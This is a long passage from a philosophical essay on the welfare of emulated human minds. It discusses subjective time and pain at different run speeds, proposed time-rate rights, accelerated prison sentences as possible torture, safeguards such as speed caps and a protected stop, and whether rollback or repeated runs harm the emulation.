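Felt duration can change without any change in the speed of vision. When researchers dropped volunteers into a net to frighten them, the fall seemed to last a long time, but the volunteers could not pick out faster flickers than usual. Schukraft found only a handful of studies that directly examined differences in the subjective experience of time in people, and none in other animals.

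An emulation whose whole brain ran at k = 1,000 would be unusual because its vision, thoughts and emotions would all speed up together. Its flicker-fusion frequency would rise to about 60,000 flashes per clock second but stay at 60 per subjective second. Testing it would only confirm k, which the operator already knew, and would show nothing more about how time felt. The animal evidence is more relevant if an operator speeds up only part of a brain. An emulation with faster vision but ordinary thought might follow a hummingbird's wings easily, while a headache might feel no longer than before.

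### An hour of pain at two speeds

Suppose an emulated man has a migraine that lasts an hour at k = 1. If an operator runs him at k = 1,000 and the migraine still lasts one subjective hour, it takes 3.6 seconds of clock time. If the migraine instead lasts a full clock hour, he experiences about 42 days of it.

| What counts | One subjective hour at k = 1,000 | One clock hour at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
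| Subjective time | As bad as the original hour | 1,000 times as bad |
| Clock time | A thousandth as bad | As bad as the original hour |

The clock-time view seems wrong about both cases. In the second, the man would have time to ask for help, wait, give up hope and ask again several hundred times. Mogensen can accept that this despair makes things worse, since he allows that what a person thinks can affect how bad a pain is. But if the migraine were so severe that the man could think of nothing else, the clock-time view would imply that 42 days of it were no worse than an hour.

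The two views also disagree about how to allocate hardware. The computers that run one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead run roughly a thousand at k = 1. If every emulation had a migraine for an hour of clock time, the total brain activity would be the same in both cases, but on the clock-time view the thousand slower emulations would suffer a thousand times as much in total as the single fast one.

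An operator who is unsure whether subjective time or clock time is the right measure for emulations should still take pain at high speed very seriously. In his summary, Mogensen gives a 10 to 30 per cent chance that differences in the rate of subjective experience between animals matter morally, whereas Schukraft had put it at 70 per cent. If an operator gives subjective time only a 20 per cent chance of being the right measure, and clock time 80 per cent, then an hour of clock time in pain at k = 1,000 is as bad in expectation as about 201 ordinary hours (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1).

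For a slow emulation at k = 0.001, one subjective hour of pain takes 1,000 clock hours. The same calculation puts its expected badness at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1,000, or about 800 ordinary hours. Doubt about the right measure is therefore no reason to slow an emulation down while it is in pain. These figures assume that the two views agree about pain at k = 1, which is a natural point of comparison but not the only possible one. The operator should treat the pain promptly at any speed.

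Even if clock time were the right measure for pain, it would not have to be the right measure for everything else that matters in a life. On a view that counts achievement as one of the good things in life, an emulation that ran fast enough to write a novel in an afternoon would benefit from that achievement as much as if it had written the novel at normal speed.

### A fast mind and a nearly frozen world

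An emulation that runs much faster than real time may have a poor life even if nothing hurts. At k = 1,000, a sentence that takes an emulated man's sister three seconds to say lasts 50 minutes for him. Her voice is far too low for him to hear, since a tone of 200 vibrations a second reaches him as one vibration every five seconds. Software could record the sentence and play it back at an ordinary pitch, but it couldn't make her answer sooner. If she replied to his letter the next day, he would have waited nearly three years.

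A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* disputes the assumption that a mind able to do a century's thinking in a day would hardly care about tomorrow. The commenter may well be right. If so, waiting would be harder on the man, because his sister's reply would still matter to him after two years of silence.

Running an emulated person faster than real time also makes neglect more dangerous. A two-day weekend alone would last him 20 days at 10 times real time, and about five and a half years at 1,000 times. Any companions would have to run at the same speed.

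A physical body is a problem too. If he controlled a full-sized robot at k = 1,000, a half-second step would seem to him to last more than eight minutes. Stronger motors would not help much, because moving an arm the same distance in a thousandth of the time takes a million times the acceleration, which would tear the arm apart.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated workers, the economist Robin Hanson argues that faster minds suit proportionally smaller bodies, because short limbs can respond faster than long ones. By this rule, an emulation at k = 2 would suit a body about the height of a toddler, and one at k = 1,000 would suit a body under two millimetres tall.

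Movement would then feel responsive, but gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to someone so small and so fast. Falling a millimetre would take about 14 subjective seconds. This near-weightlessness might make the emulation feel sick. Air would also seem much thicker.

The computer would not fit inside such a body, so it would have to send its signals from nearby. At k = 1,000, the cautious limit of 40 milliseconds for headset delay becomes 40 microseconds of real time. The computer would therefore have to be within about four kilometres of the body, compared with 4,000 kilometres at k = 1.

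A simulated body has none of these difficulties, because its makers can speed up gravity, air and limbs along with the brain. Very fast emulations would therefore probably live in virtual worlds. They could still watch the physical world, but a street lamp flickering a hundred times a second would brighten and dim every ten subjective seconds, and nobody in the street would appear to move.

### A slow mind among fast ones

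Slow running may be the more immediate concern, since some large brain simulations have run at least a thousand times slower than real time. At k = 0.001, a conversation that felt like ten minutes to the emulated man would take his sister a week, so she would have to leave recorded messages and come back for the answers. If she had 40 years left to live, she would die about two weeks into his subjective life. He would suffer one bereavement after another, with no time to recover in between.

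He also couldn't protect himself. If the company that owned his computer gave 30 days' notice that it was closing, he would experience that as 43 minutes in which to read the letter, find a new host and arrange the transfer. A fire alarm that rang for ten minutes would seem to him to last 0.6 seconds. In a full-sized robot body, he would hit the floor before he noticed he was falling.

More moderate slowing might be tolerable. At k = 0.5, someone working in a virtual office might notice only that colleagues outside answered quickly and that the weeks went by too fast. But the people around him would age twice as fast as he did, and unless the law counted his subjective time, a two-year training course with a fixed end date would give him only one year to learn.

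A slow emulation depends more on other people than a fast one does, because outsiders can act many times before it can respond once. A fast emulation in trouble may wait a long time for help, but it has plenty of time to work out what to say.

### Changing everything at once

If the operator changes the speed of the brain, body and world together, the emulation cannot detect the change from anything inside its world. Its watch, its pulse, a falling cup and the virtual sun all change speed by the same factor as its thoughts. An emulation can measure time only by comparing one process with another, and these comparisons all give the same results as before.

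Speeding up only an emulation's brain would make its own arms seem sluggish and could make it sick. Speeding up its brain, body and environment together would avoid both problems, but the emulation could not tell if it was being run too fast or too slowly, so it could not complain. In a closed world, it might live 50 subjective years in a few weeks of clock time without suspecting it, and it might not mind if everyone it loved lived there too.

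An emulation can notice the change through contact with the outside world. If it received one letter a day at k = 1, it would receive one every ten subjective days at k = 10, and might think its family had lost interest. It could not tell from memory that the operator had changed k. An accurate clock showing outside time would be a simple way to prevent this misunderstanding, but the emulation would still have to trust whoever supplied it.

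### A right to live in real time

In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can interact properly with society outside the computer. The Gizmodo writer wanted to add such "time-rate rights" to an earlier list of rights for conscious emulations, which included the right not to be shut down against one's will.

A legal right to run at the same speed as others would meet a real need for emulations, though humans have never required one. Someone could change a single speed setting and make an emulation lose its friends, its job and its chance to object to anything, or make a short prison sentence feel very long.

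If the cost of computing limited human emulations to a speed of k = 0.1, a strict right to real time would forbid anyone to run one. A dying person might prefer a slow life to none, and it would be harsh to refuse him for his own protection. It would be reasonable, though, to tell him before the scan how quickly his family would age, and to ask more than once whether he still wanted to go ahead.

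Not every emulation would want to run in real time. Suppose a woman has lived at k = 1,000 for decades of subjective time with a husband and friends who run at the same speed. Moving her to k = 1 would put her in the position of the slow man, since her friends would live through nearly three years for each of her days. Even if she slowed to k = 1 only for a ten-minute call with the outside world, she would miss a week of their lives. She needs to run at the same speed as the people she cares about, and for most of the first emulations those people would be ordinary humans.

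The best version of the right would therefore let an emulation choose real time when the hardware allows it, but not require it. It would also entitle an emulation to know its own speed, because one that doesn't know it has been slowed down cannot ask for a different speed. An emulation that has to run slowly would need deadlines measured in its own subjective time. The man at k = 0.001 would then get his 30 days' notice as he experiences them, so the company would have to keep his computer running for 82 years. A company is unlikely to agree to that, so he would probably need someone outside with the authority to act for him at ordinary speed.

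## Accelerated time as punishment or torture

An operator who can speed up an emulation without its noticing could use the speed setting to punish it. The best-known discussion of this idea is *Enhanced punishment*, a post by the philosopher Rebecca Roache on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. It responded to a case from August 2013, in which an English court gave life sentences to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and murdered. Roache called their minimum term of 30 years "almost laughably inadequate" and described four technologies that might make such sentences harsher: longer lifespans, mind uploading, ways of making time seem slower, and robot prison officers.

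Uploading would be the fastest way to serve a long sentence. Roache cited Bostrom's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours (more exactly, about eight and three-quarters). An uploaded criminal could therefore serve a 1,000-year sentence in that time, undergo what would feel like several centuries of treatment in a few more hours, and return to the world "fully rehabilitated" the same day.

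### What Roache proposed and what the press reported

Roache's post assumed that retribution was appropriate in this case. She concluded that technology could make punishment more severe "without resorting to inhumane methods", but she didn't call for anyone to build it. She also doubted that uploading would ever be a workable punishment, because we may never know whether scanning a brain moves the person into the computer, copies him or kills him.

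In March 2014 the magazine Aeon published an interview with Roache and two colleagues, Sandberg and Hannah Maslen, and warned in its introduction of an "artificial hell". The Daily Mail attributed the idea to "scientists at Oxford University" in a story that also ran in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka) as *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years?*. Motherboard wrote that the team had "proposed" it. Later that month, Roache explained in *The future of punishment* that she was a philosopher, endorsed none of these punishments and wanted people to assess them before anyone could use them.

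Ari Schulman of The New Atlantis was not convinced, and said that Roache had given detailed reasons for the punishments but no ethical objections to them. That is nearly true of the original post. It does say that the meaning of "humane" is debatable, but Roache edited the paragraph containing that remark after a commenter had brought up torture. She later admitted that the post was much more emotional than her usual writing. Schulman also charged that she was really campaigning for these punishments, which is hard to reconcile with her repeated statements that she does not endorse them.

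She kept one claim from the post. Retributivists believe that a punishment should be proportional to the crime, but the law forbids punishments as cruel as the worst crimes. They might therefore welcome a technology that made punishment more severe without making it inhumane. It is fair to ask whether a fast sentence could be such a punishment, even if nobody wants to impose one.

### "White Christmas"

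The usual fictional example is "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which people use accelerated isolation for two purposes. In one case, a company has made a digital copy of a woman called Greta to run her house, and the copy refuses to work. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, a trainer called Matt leaves the copy alone in an empty white room for three weeks, which pass for him in seconds. When the copy still refuses, he repeats the treatment with six months, and it gives in. If the six months took him five seconds, the copy ran about three million times faster than real time.

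Later, the police keep a copy of a murder suspect, Joe, in a simulated cabin for five subjective years, until he confesses. They use his confession to convict the original Joe. An officer then sets the copy to experience 1,000 years a minute, with the same Christmas song playing over and over. At that speed, about 526 million times normal, two days would last him nearly 2.9 million years.

Matt uses isolation to make the copy work, and he stops when she obeys. The officer wants nothing from Joe's copy, and no court has sentenced it. The copy remembers the killing, but it did not exist when the original Joe committed it, and the original is in a cell awaiting his own punishment.

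### The case for fast sentences

The argument for fast sentences is that a prison term is severe largely because of how long the prisoner experiences it. For an emulation, that length depends on its subjective speed, k, as well as on clock time, so a court could impose a very long sentence, finish it quickly and save most of the cost of a prison.

Accelerating a prison sentence would not necessarily save money. When The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* appeared, keeping someone in a British prison cost more than £30,000 a year, so 1,000 years would cost over £30 million. An accelerated sentence would save on guards, food and buildings, but simulating 1,000 subjective years takes the same number of calculations at any speed. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking model of the brain, finishing those calculations in a day would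 take hundreds of thousands of machines as powerful as today's largest supercomputer.

David Wallace, a commenter on Roache's original post, made the more basic objection that states could already use whips, racks and starvation diets, and that decent states refuse to because it is wrong to inflict that much suffering on anyone. Roache replied that a punishment may be harsher than today's most severe sentences without being inhumane. That may be true, but a sentence more than 30 times as long as the one she complained about would probably be inhumane.

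Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, pointed out that most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra years of life might benefit them even in prison. The state could be sure of harming them only by making those years not worth living, which he thought would amount to torture.

His point is stronger against accelerated sentences than against longer lifespans. An ordinary prisoner loses years that he could have spent with his children. A prisoner who serves 1,000 simulated years within a day loses only that day with them, so nearly all the severity of his sentence has to come from how bad the simulated years are. A retributivist could answer that the loss of freedom is itself the punishment, however pleasant the prison, but without the sentence the prisoner would not have had those 1,000 years to be free in.

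### Retribution and the choice of clock

A court that wants to give an offender what he deserves has to decide whether to measure the sentence in clock time or subjective time. The 1,000-year sentence lasts less than nine hours in clock time, which would make it far too lenient for murder, but it lasts the full 1,000 years in subjective time, the measure favoured by the earlier comparison of fast and slow pain. The choice also matters for slow emulations, since one running at k = 0.001 would experience 30 clock years in prison as 11 days.

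Counting subjective time would not show that anyone deserves 1,000 years. American courts hand down such terms. The Week's *UK considers huge US-style jail terms to avoid 'whole-life' ban* mentions Ariel Castro, who held three women captive for a decade and received life plus 1,000 years. He killed himself about a month later. The 1,000 years were mainly a way to express how terrible his crimes were, since nobody expected him to serve them. If the prisoner were an emulation, the state could enforce such a sentence in full, even though the judge had meant it as a symbol.

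Sandberg made a related point in the comments on Roache's post. If the law accepts that a man with a 1,000-year sentence will die with 970 years unserved, its measure of what he deserves must be very rough. It would be reckless to use such a rough measure to justify centuries more imprisonment.

Roache herself gives a reason to doubt that more years would make the punishment fit the crime. In *More cyborg justice*, an April 2014 interview, she suggests that nobody would choose Daniel Pelka's fate over his killers' prison term. She infers that long, milder suffering can't always match brief, extreme suffering. If no number of years could match it, raising k would not help. If some number could, a judge would have to decide how many centuries of prison are as bad as the torture of a child, and it is hard to see what evidence the judge could use.

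### Deterrence, public protection and reform

Deterrence depends on what potential offenders imagine. Some might be terrified of 1,000 years in a simulated cell, while others would see only that the prisoner was released the same day. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary prisons, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that making long sentences longer deters few people, and that the likelihood of being caught matters more. This gives little reason to expect extra simulated centuries to deter many more people. A government that cared only about deterrence wouldn't need to run the sentence, as long as the public believed that it had.

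A fast sentence does almost nothing to contain an offender, because he is away from the public for only a few hours. Barnold Law's *Robot Ethics* (2013) criticised Roache's post for treating prison as retribution and ignoring containment. Roache did suggest that the offender might afterwards live in exile in a simulated world, but the exile would then protect the public without the fast sentence. Slowing him down would work better for containment. At k = 0.001 he would be away for 30 years and experience only 11 days of confinement, though by his release his parents would be dead and his children middle-aged.

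The best reason to run an offender quickly is reform. Suppose a young man agreed to two years of training and therapy at k = 365. He would finish in two days and still have his youth ahead of him. His teachers and fellow students would have to be emulations running at the same speed, and they would need to agree to it too. Roache asks whether centuries of treatment might reform people whom nobody can reform now, and whether it would be fair to hold someone that long for a slight chance of success.

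More time in prison won't necessarily help. The Howard League's *Sentencing inflation* (2024), written by senior judges, says that imprisonment has not proved an opportunity for effective rehabilitation, and a higher k would not make a bad prison better. An offender held alone would also face the dangers of isolation for far longer than any prisoner has endured it. Sandberg is more hopeful about long sentences in general, because people adapt and "are good at finding hope even in minor things", but no one has studied adaptation over periods longer than decades.

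Even an offender who kept his sanity might not be the same person by the end of the sentence. In an Aeon interview quoted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Roache says that someone who offended at 40 might be "an entirely different person at 940". Punishing him then would mean punishing one person for another's crime. He might no longer remember the crime, and he would have to go home that evening to a wife he had last seen 1,000 years before.

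Of these aims, only retribution seems to call for a longer experience of suffering. Sandberg thinks reform and public protection are better reasons for punishment, partly because researchers can test whether a sentence achieves them. He also observes that neither aim benefits from extra suffering.

### Torture law and the prospect of release

In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on the same blog, Luke Davies argues that these sentences would be torture. He worries most about a drug that would speed up a prisoner's thoughts but not his surroundings, leaving him alone with his thoughts for what felt like years. An emulation would avoid that problem if its world ran at the same speed as its mind. Davies thinks 1,000 years of simulated hard labour would still do severe psychological harm, although it could not injure the body. He admits he has no principle for separating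 severe punishment from torture.

International law already defines torture, though not with emulations in mind. The United Nations Convention against Torture covers severe physical or mental suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment or coercion, with the involvement or consent of a public official. It excludes suffering that results only from lawful sanctions, so a government might try to exempt accelerated sentences by legalizing them. But the Convention also prohibits cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment that falls short of torture, and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading punishment with no exception for lawful sanctions.

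Many legal limits are lengths of time, so they depend on which clock a court uses. The UN's minimum rules for prisoners forbid more than 15 consecutive days of solitary confinement, and at k = 1,000,000 an emulation would pass that limit in 1.3 seconds of clock time. US criminal law on torture requires mental harm to be "prolonged". A defence lawyer could argue that harm lasting a few seconds was not prolonged, and a court would have to reject clock time to convict.

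In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld an appeal by three British murderers against whole-life sentences that gave them no prospect of release (McSmith, 2014, *'Life should mean life' for prison sentences despite what Europe decides*). The court held that a life prisoner must have some possibility of release and of a review, and it noted wide international support for a review within 25 years. British ministers considered 100-year terms to get round the ruling. In 2017 the court accepted the British system, after English judges clarified that ministers could release such prisoners in exceptional circumstances.

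An accelerated 1,000-year sentence has a definite release date, possibly the same day, but the prisoner would have to live through more than ten human lifetimes to reach it. The court was concerned that someone without hope of release cannot atone and has no reason to change, so it makes sense to count the years as the prisoner experiences them. He would be due a review after 25 of those years, about 13 minutes after the sentence began, and would then experience years of waiting while a human judge read his file.

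A government that uploads someone in order to punish him can't consistently argue that human rights law doesn't protect the emulation because it is only software. The state has a reason to punish the emulation only if it is the man who committed the crime, and in that case he keeps his rights.

Roache suspects that people often call a punishment humane because they are used to it. She may be right about prison. American prisons may have held as many as 80,000 people in solitary confinement, according to *Is Solitary Confinement A Form Of Torture?* (Inside Science, 2014). That is a reason to examine existing punishments more closely, but it does not make a new and much longer one acceptable.

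### Why private abuse is the greater danger

A state would have to pass a law, hold trials and answer appeals to impose accelerated sentences, while someone with a stolen copy of an emulation would need only a computer. Torture law would also apply less readily to a private individual, because the UN definition requires an official's involvement or consent. Matt's treatment of Greta's copy might fall outside it, since he was working for a company. Ordinary assault laws would not help the copy either unless they recognised it as a possible victim.

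Cruelty to a person with a living body has practical limits. The abuser gets tired, the victim may die, and a prisoner needs food, a room and a guard. Roache argues that prison staff also limit harshness, because their own safety depends on keeping prisoners fairly content. Wallace doubts this, given how cruel many prisons have been. Witnesses are an imperfect safeguard too. Daniel Pelka died even though neighbours said they had heard him screaming at night.

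With an emulation, even these weak limits mostly disappear. A program inflicting the abuse does not get tired, the victim need not die, and an abuser could repeat an ordeal from a saved state. Neighbours would hear nothing. The abuser would pay only for hardware and electricity, although most people still could not afford a million-fold speed-up. But a modest speed-up would be bad enough, since even at k = 10 a weekend of isolation would last 20 days for the emulation.

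Speed also makes rescue harder, because the ordeal can be over before anyone outside notices. The abuser may have practical motives rather than sadistic ones. Matt is doing a job, and a company with thousands of reluctant copies to train might use the same method because it is quick. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) warns that methods invented for the worst offenders are soon used on anyone without power. An emulated worker who had committed no crime would be an easy target.

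### Chomanski on institutions

Chomanski argues that the vulnerability of emulations is mainly a problem for institutional design, and less one for the conscience of individual scientists. He imagines a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to save a frozen embryo. The embryo will grow into a person with a good chance of a decent life, but with an implant that lets Balthasar alter that person's moods and intelligence, or kill them, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Among ordinary, mostly self-interested people, Chomanski thinks the answer depends on whether institutions would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

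The obvious safeguards are a licence to create emulations, monitoring, and penalties for abuse. Chomanski warns that the people running them would be no more virtuous than the people they regulated, and that businesses might capture the licensing body. He cites studies in which child-protection investigations had no measurable effect on children's wellbeing. He also doubts Sandberg's proposal that emulations should own their hardware and have it encrypted or protected against tampering, because somebody would still have to enforce the rules.

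Chomanski prefers competition. Emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose citizenship in whichever country treated them best. An agency that neglected its clients would lose them. This might work well for an emulation that had a job and could contact the outside world, but it would do little for Greta's copy, who had no money, no contact with anyone but Matt and no way to leave. It would also do little for prisoners, who could hardly be free to switch to a more lenient jailer.

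Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and keep part of the damages. The same arrangement could protect an isolated human emulation if someone found out about it. He suggests that agencies might discover secret laboratories by their energy use. That would be more likely to expose the fastest runs than a single emulation running slowly.

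### Speed caps, records and a protected stop

A cap on speed limits how long, in subjective time, an emulation can suffer before help arrives. If an inspector needs R hours to respond, and nobody should have to wait more than D subjective hours for help, then the speed-up factor k must not exceed D ÷ R. With a one-hour response and a limit of one subjective day, the cap would be 24 times normal speed. A universal cap would be unfair to emulations that had chosen to live fast among friends. A default cap would be better, lifted for any emulation that asked, provided it had company and emergency help at its own speed.

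Audit records would show who changed the speed, when, and whether the emulation had any contact with others. They would not need to include its thoughts, so they would intrude little on its privacy. An operator could falsify records kept on its own machines, so an outside body should receive copies as the emulation runs. Even accurate records would usually reveal abuse only after it had happened. If an inspector took one minute to notice abuse at k = 1,000,000, the emulation would already have endured it for nearly two subjective years.

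A protected stop would let the emulation pause itself with a signal that the operator could not block, and stay paused until someone independent had examined the case. Unlike an inspector, the stop would run at the emulation's own speed, so the emulation would experience the same short delay at any k. The stop would also have to work for an emulation that was paralysed or too confused to remember a password.

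An abuser could defeat such a stop by threatening the emulation into not using it, by editing its brain so that it never wanted to stop, or by running a stolen copy on a machine that lacked the feature. The stop would be most useful against careless or greedy operators who otherwise followed the rules, and they would probably far outnumber thieves. A state that wanted to impose accelerated sentences would have to disable the stop for convicts, the emulations that needed it most, because almost any convict facing 1,000 years would use it within the first second.

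## Pausing an emulation and restoring earlier states

A protected stop would pause an emulation. The computer would stop updating the brain model but keep its state, so the run could continue later from the same point. Pausing is one of five operations that become possible once a mind runs on a computer.

| Operation | What the operator does | Effect on experience | Effect on memory | Effect on continued existence |
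|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the run and keeps its state | None until the run continues | None | None, if someone restarts it |
| Checkpoint | Saves a copy of the complete state | None | None | Makes a later recovery possible |
| Rollback | Replaces the present state with an earlier checkpoint | Cannot undo what the emulation has already felt | Removes everything since the checkpoint | Disputed |
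| Copy | Starts a second run from the same state | Creates a second stream of experience | Both runs remember the same past | Two people can claim to be the original |
| Edit | Changes part of the state | Depends on the change | Can remove, alter or invent memories | Depends on how much changes |

Restoring an emulation to an earlier state is cruder than editing its memories, but much easier. The connections that store the memory of one bad afternoon probably also store many other things, and nobody knows how to remove that memory alone. Restoring a checkpoint requires no understanding of the brain, but the body and environment have to be restored too, because an emulation that remembered sitting in one room would be confused to find itself standing in another.

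### Ten hours lived and one remembered

Suppose a researcher wants to test ten versions of a simulated hand on the emulated librarian. He saves a checkpoint at 9 a.m., runs a one-hour session in real time, restores the checkpoint and tries the next version. He keeps only the tenth run. If restoring takes no time, the last session ends at 7 p.m. The librarian has lived through ten hours of testing by then, but she remembers only the last hour and thinks it is 10 a.m.

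Suppose an emulation goes through ten sessions in a day, each including six minutes of pain, and is restored to the same earlier state before each one. She experiences an hour of pain in total, but if asked that evening, she would honestly report six minutes because she remembers only the last session.

No run would feel like a repeat, because each starts with the same memories. If the researcher had explained the plan beforehand, the emulated person could work out at the start of any run that she had a nine in ten chance of losing the coming hour.

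Copies could produce the same result faster. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulated workers to be copies that are deleted after a short task. Ten copies of the librarian could each test one hand at the same time, and nine would then be deleted.

### Whether forgotten suffering counts

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hospital where patients have to stay awake for a safe but agonising operation. Afterwards, a drug removes their memories of it. Parfit imagines waking up there without knowing whether he had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would much prefer to have had the ten hours. Savulescu's *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* retells a version of the case for doctors.

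In Parfit's second version of the case, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Parfit would still rather have had five hours of pain yesterday than two hours yesterday and another today. He is relieved that the pain is over, whether or not he has forgotten it, so his preference in the first version doesn't seem to show that forgotten pain doesn't matter.

Parfit also argues that expecting to forget a pain is no reason not to mind it. If it were, a dying man would have no reason to mind that his death will be painful, since he won't remember that either. Before the first session, the librarian has all ten painful hours ahead of her, and she has as much reason to object to the nine she will forget as to the one she will remember.

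Parfit mentions a more extreme view, that "a double dose of amnesia is as good as an anaesthetic". On this view, people need not worry about a future pain if they will not remember their lives while they feel it or remember the pain afterwards. He calls the claim controversial, and his own case does not test it because his patients keep their memories during surgery. An operator could create the double amnesia by editing out the librarian's memories, running a painful test and restoring the checkpoint. Even if she had no selfish reason to fear the test, the operator would still have caused someone pain.

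Midazolam, a common hospital sedative, stops people from forming new memories but does little to relieve pain, so doctors often give a painkiller with it. Patients may groan or answer questions during a procedure and later believe they slept through it.

Something similar can happen under general anaesthesia. In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and his colleagues used a cuff to keep a muscle-relaxing drug out of one forearm, so that patients could still move that hand. Just after doctors inserted a breathing tube, 12 of 260 patients squeezed the hand on request, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. Only about one or two surgical patients in a thousand later remember being awake. The results suggest that many more people feel something than remember it, although a squeeze does not prove full awareness.

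Forgetting can still reduce the total harm, because a person who has forgotten an ordeal doesn't relive it or dread the next one. Ordinary amnesia provides only some of this relief. In 2010 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues showed sad film clips to five people with severe amnesia, who went on feeling sad after they had forgotten the clips. A rollback would remove the sadness too. If a painful session has to take place, rolling it back may therefore be kinder than leaving the emulation to remember it, though the session itself is still painful.

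### Whether a rollback is a death

Restoring a checkpoint rescues an emulation if an accident has destroyed its running state. Linssen and Lemmens suggest that death would become a matter of degree for emulations, because restoring an older backup would lose more memories. Sandberg similarly told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad as ordinary deaths.

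Rolling back an emulation that is running normally is harder to judge, because the operator causes the loss. The librarian at the end of the third session has thoughts and plans that nobody will have once the researcher restores the checkpoint. She might reasonably ask whether restoring it will make her forget an hour or kill her.

On Parfit's view, survival matters because of what he calls Relation R, which is made up of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a day or carrying out an intention formed that day, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. For Parfit, Relation R can hold even if the same brain does not continue.

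Parfit had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour, but he later remembered only the first half of it. Because he would forget any decision he made in the second half-hour, he had to write it down as if for someone else. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

Parfit compares the pill to an imagined machine that sends a perfect replica of him to Mars but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. In one variant, the replica is created only after he dies. This closely resembles a rollback, since the replica starts from an earlier state of a man who lived on after the scan. Parfit thinks that if the gap is short, his relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters in survival. He admits this is hard to believe, because the dying man would have to trace his hopes back to the moment of the scan and then forward into the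 replica's life.

Critics could object that a person who takes a sleeping pill keeps the same brain, whereas a rollback overwrites the later state. But anyone who thinks an emulation can be the same person as the scanned original already accepts that being the same person doesn't require having the same brain. Someone who thinks it does would probably say that scanning creates a new person, and might say the same of every rollback.

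The length of the gap matters a great deal on Parfit's view. He thinks an overlap of ten seconds or ten minutes is trivial, but that a replica who split off forty years ago would be a much poorer substitute for survival. That replica would also have lived separately for forty years, which a restored emulation has not, so a forty-year rollback would create a smaller difference, though still a huge one.

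| Gap | What the later self might lose | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Part of a conversation | Concussion that wipes out the moment before a fall |
| One day | A decision, a quarrel or some good news | A temporary attack of amnesia |
| One year | A friendship, or the work of getting used to a new body | Amnesia after a serious head injury |
| Ten years | A marriage, a child or a change of values | Loss of a decade of memories |

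The last case happened in 2013 to the Italian doctor Pierdante Piccioni, who lost about 12 years of memories in a car crash and woke believing it was 2001. His sons had grown up, and his wife looked older than he expected. He eventually went back to medicine. Most people would say he had lost 12 years, not that the man of early 2013 had died.

An emulation would lose more in a ten-year rollback than Piccioni lost in the crash. Amnesia usually spares many skills and habits, including ones that people learned during the years they have forgotten. A rollback would also erase every skill and habit the emulation had learned in those ten years.

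The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a way to make the judgement gradual in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argues that the strength of a person's interest in a future depends on how good that future would be and on how closely it is tied to the person's present mind. He calls this a time-relative interest. For an emulation facing rollback, the idea gives a rough formula:

loss = (value of continuing × tie to own future) − (value of the restored life × tie to the restored self)

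Suppose an emulated man has 40 good years ahead whether he continues or is restored from a checkpoint. If he continues, his tie to his future self is 1. If the checkpoint is a minute old, his tie to the restored self is almost 1, so he loses almost nothing. If it is ten years old and the tie is only 0.5, he loses the equivalent of 20 good years (40 × 1 − 40 × 0.5).

Now suppose a trauma has made each of his remaining years only 0.4 times as good. Continuing is then worth 16 good years to him and a rollback is worth 20, so the rollback would benefit him even though it removes a decade.

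The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such ties. McMahan also thinks that a person survives only if enough of the same brain can still support consciousness, and it is unclear what would count as the same brain in a computer. But the formula explains why a short rollback seems like forgetting and a long one more like death, without a sharp line between them. The formula leaves out losses to other people, such as a wife whom the man married eight years ago and would no longer know.

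### Whether an exact repeat adds anything

The librarian's ten sessions differed because the researcher changed the hand each time. If he had changed nothing and had given the program the same random numbers, she would have gone through exactly the same hour ten times. Someone might argue that the nine repeats would have added no pain because they contained no new experience.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. He defends Duplication with several arguments:

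- On Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain. Torturing someone would also do less harm, or none, if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere.
- If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any new pain or pleasure.
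- In such a universe, some observers would measure the temperature of space wrongly. Their experiences would be far rarer than accurate ones, which is why a measurement counts as evidence. Unification would count each kind of experience only once, and so remove this difference in frequency.
- A brain could start producing experience at 10:32 p.m., when it entered a state that had never existed before, and stop at 10:34 because its next states had already occurred in another galaxy.

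The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps their parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that the person never moves during the swaps but ends up at the other end, and so must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about personal identity, but each lump of brain matter still has its own experience throughout.

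Bostrom's examples mostly involve brains that exist at the same time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, extend the idea to successive runs. They tentatively propose that running a program twice, even on the same computer, produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once.

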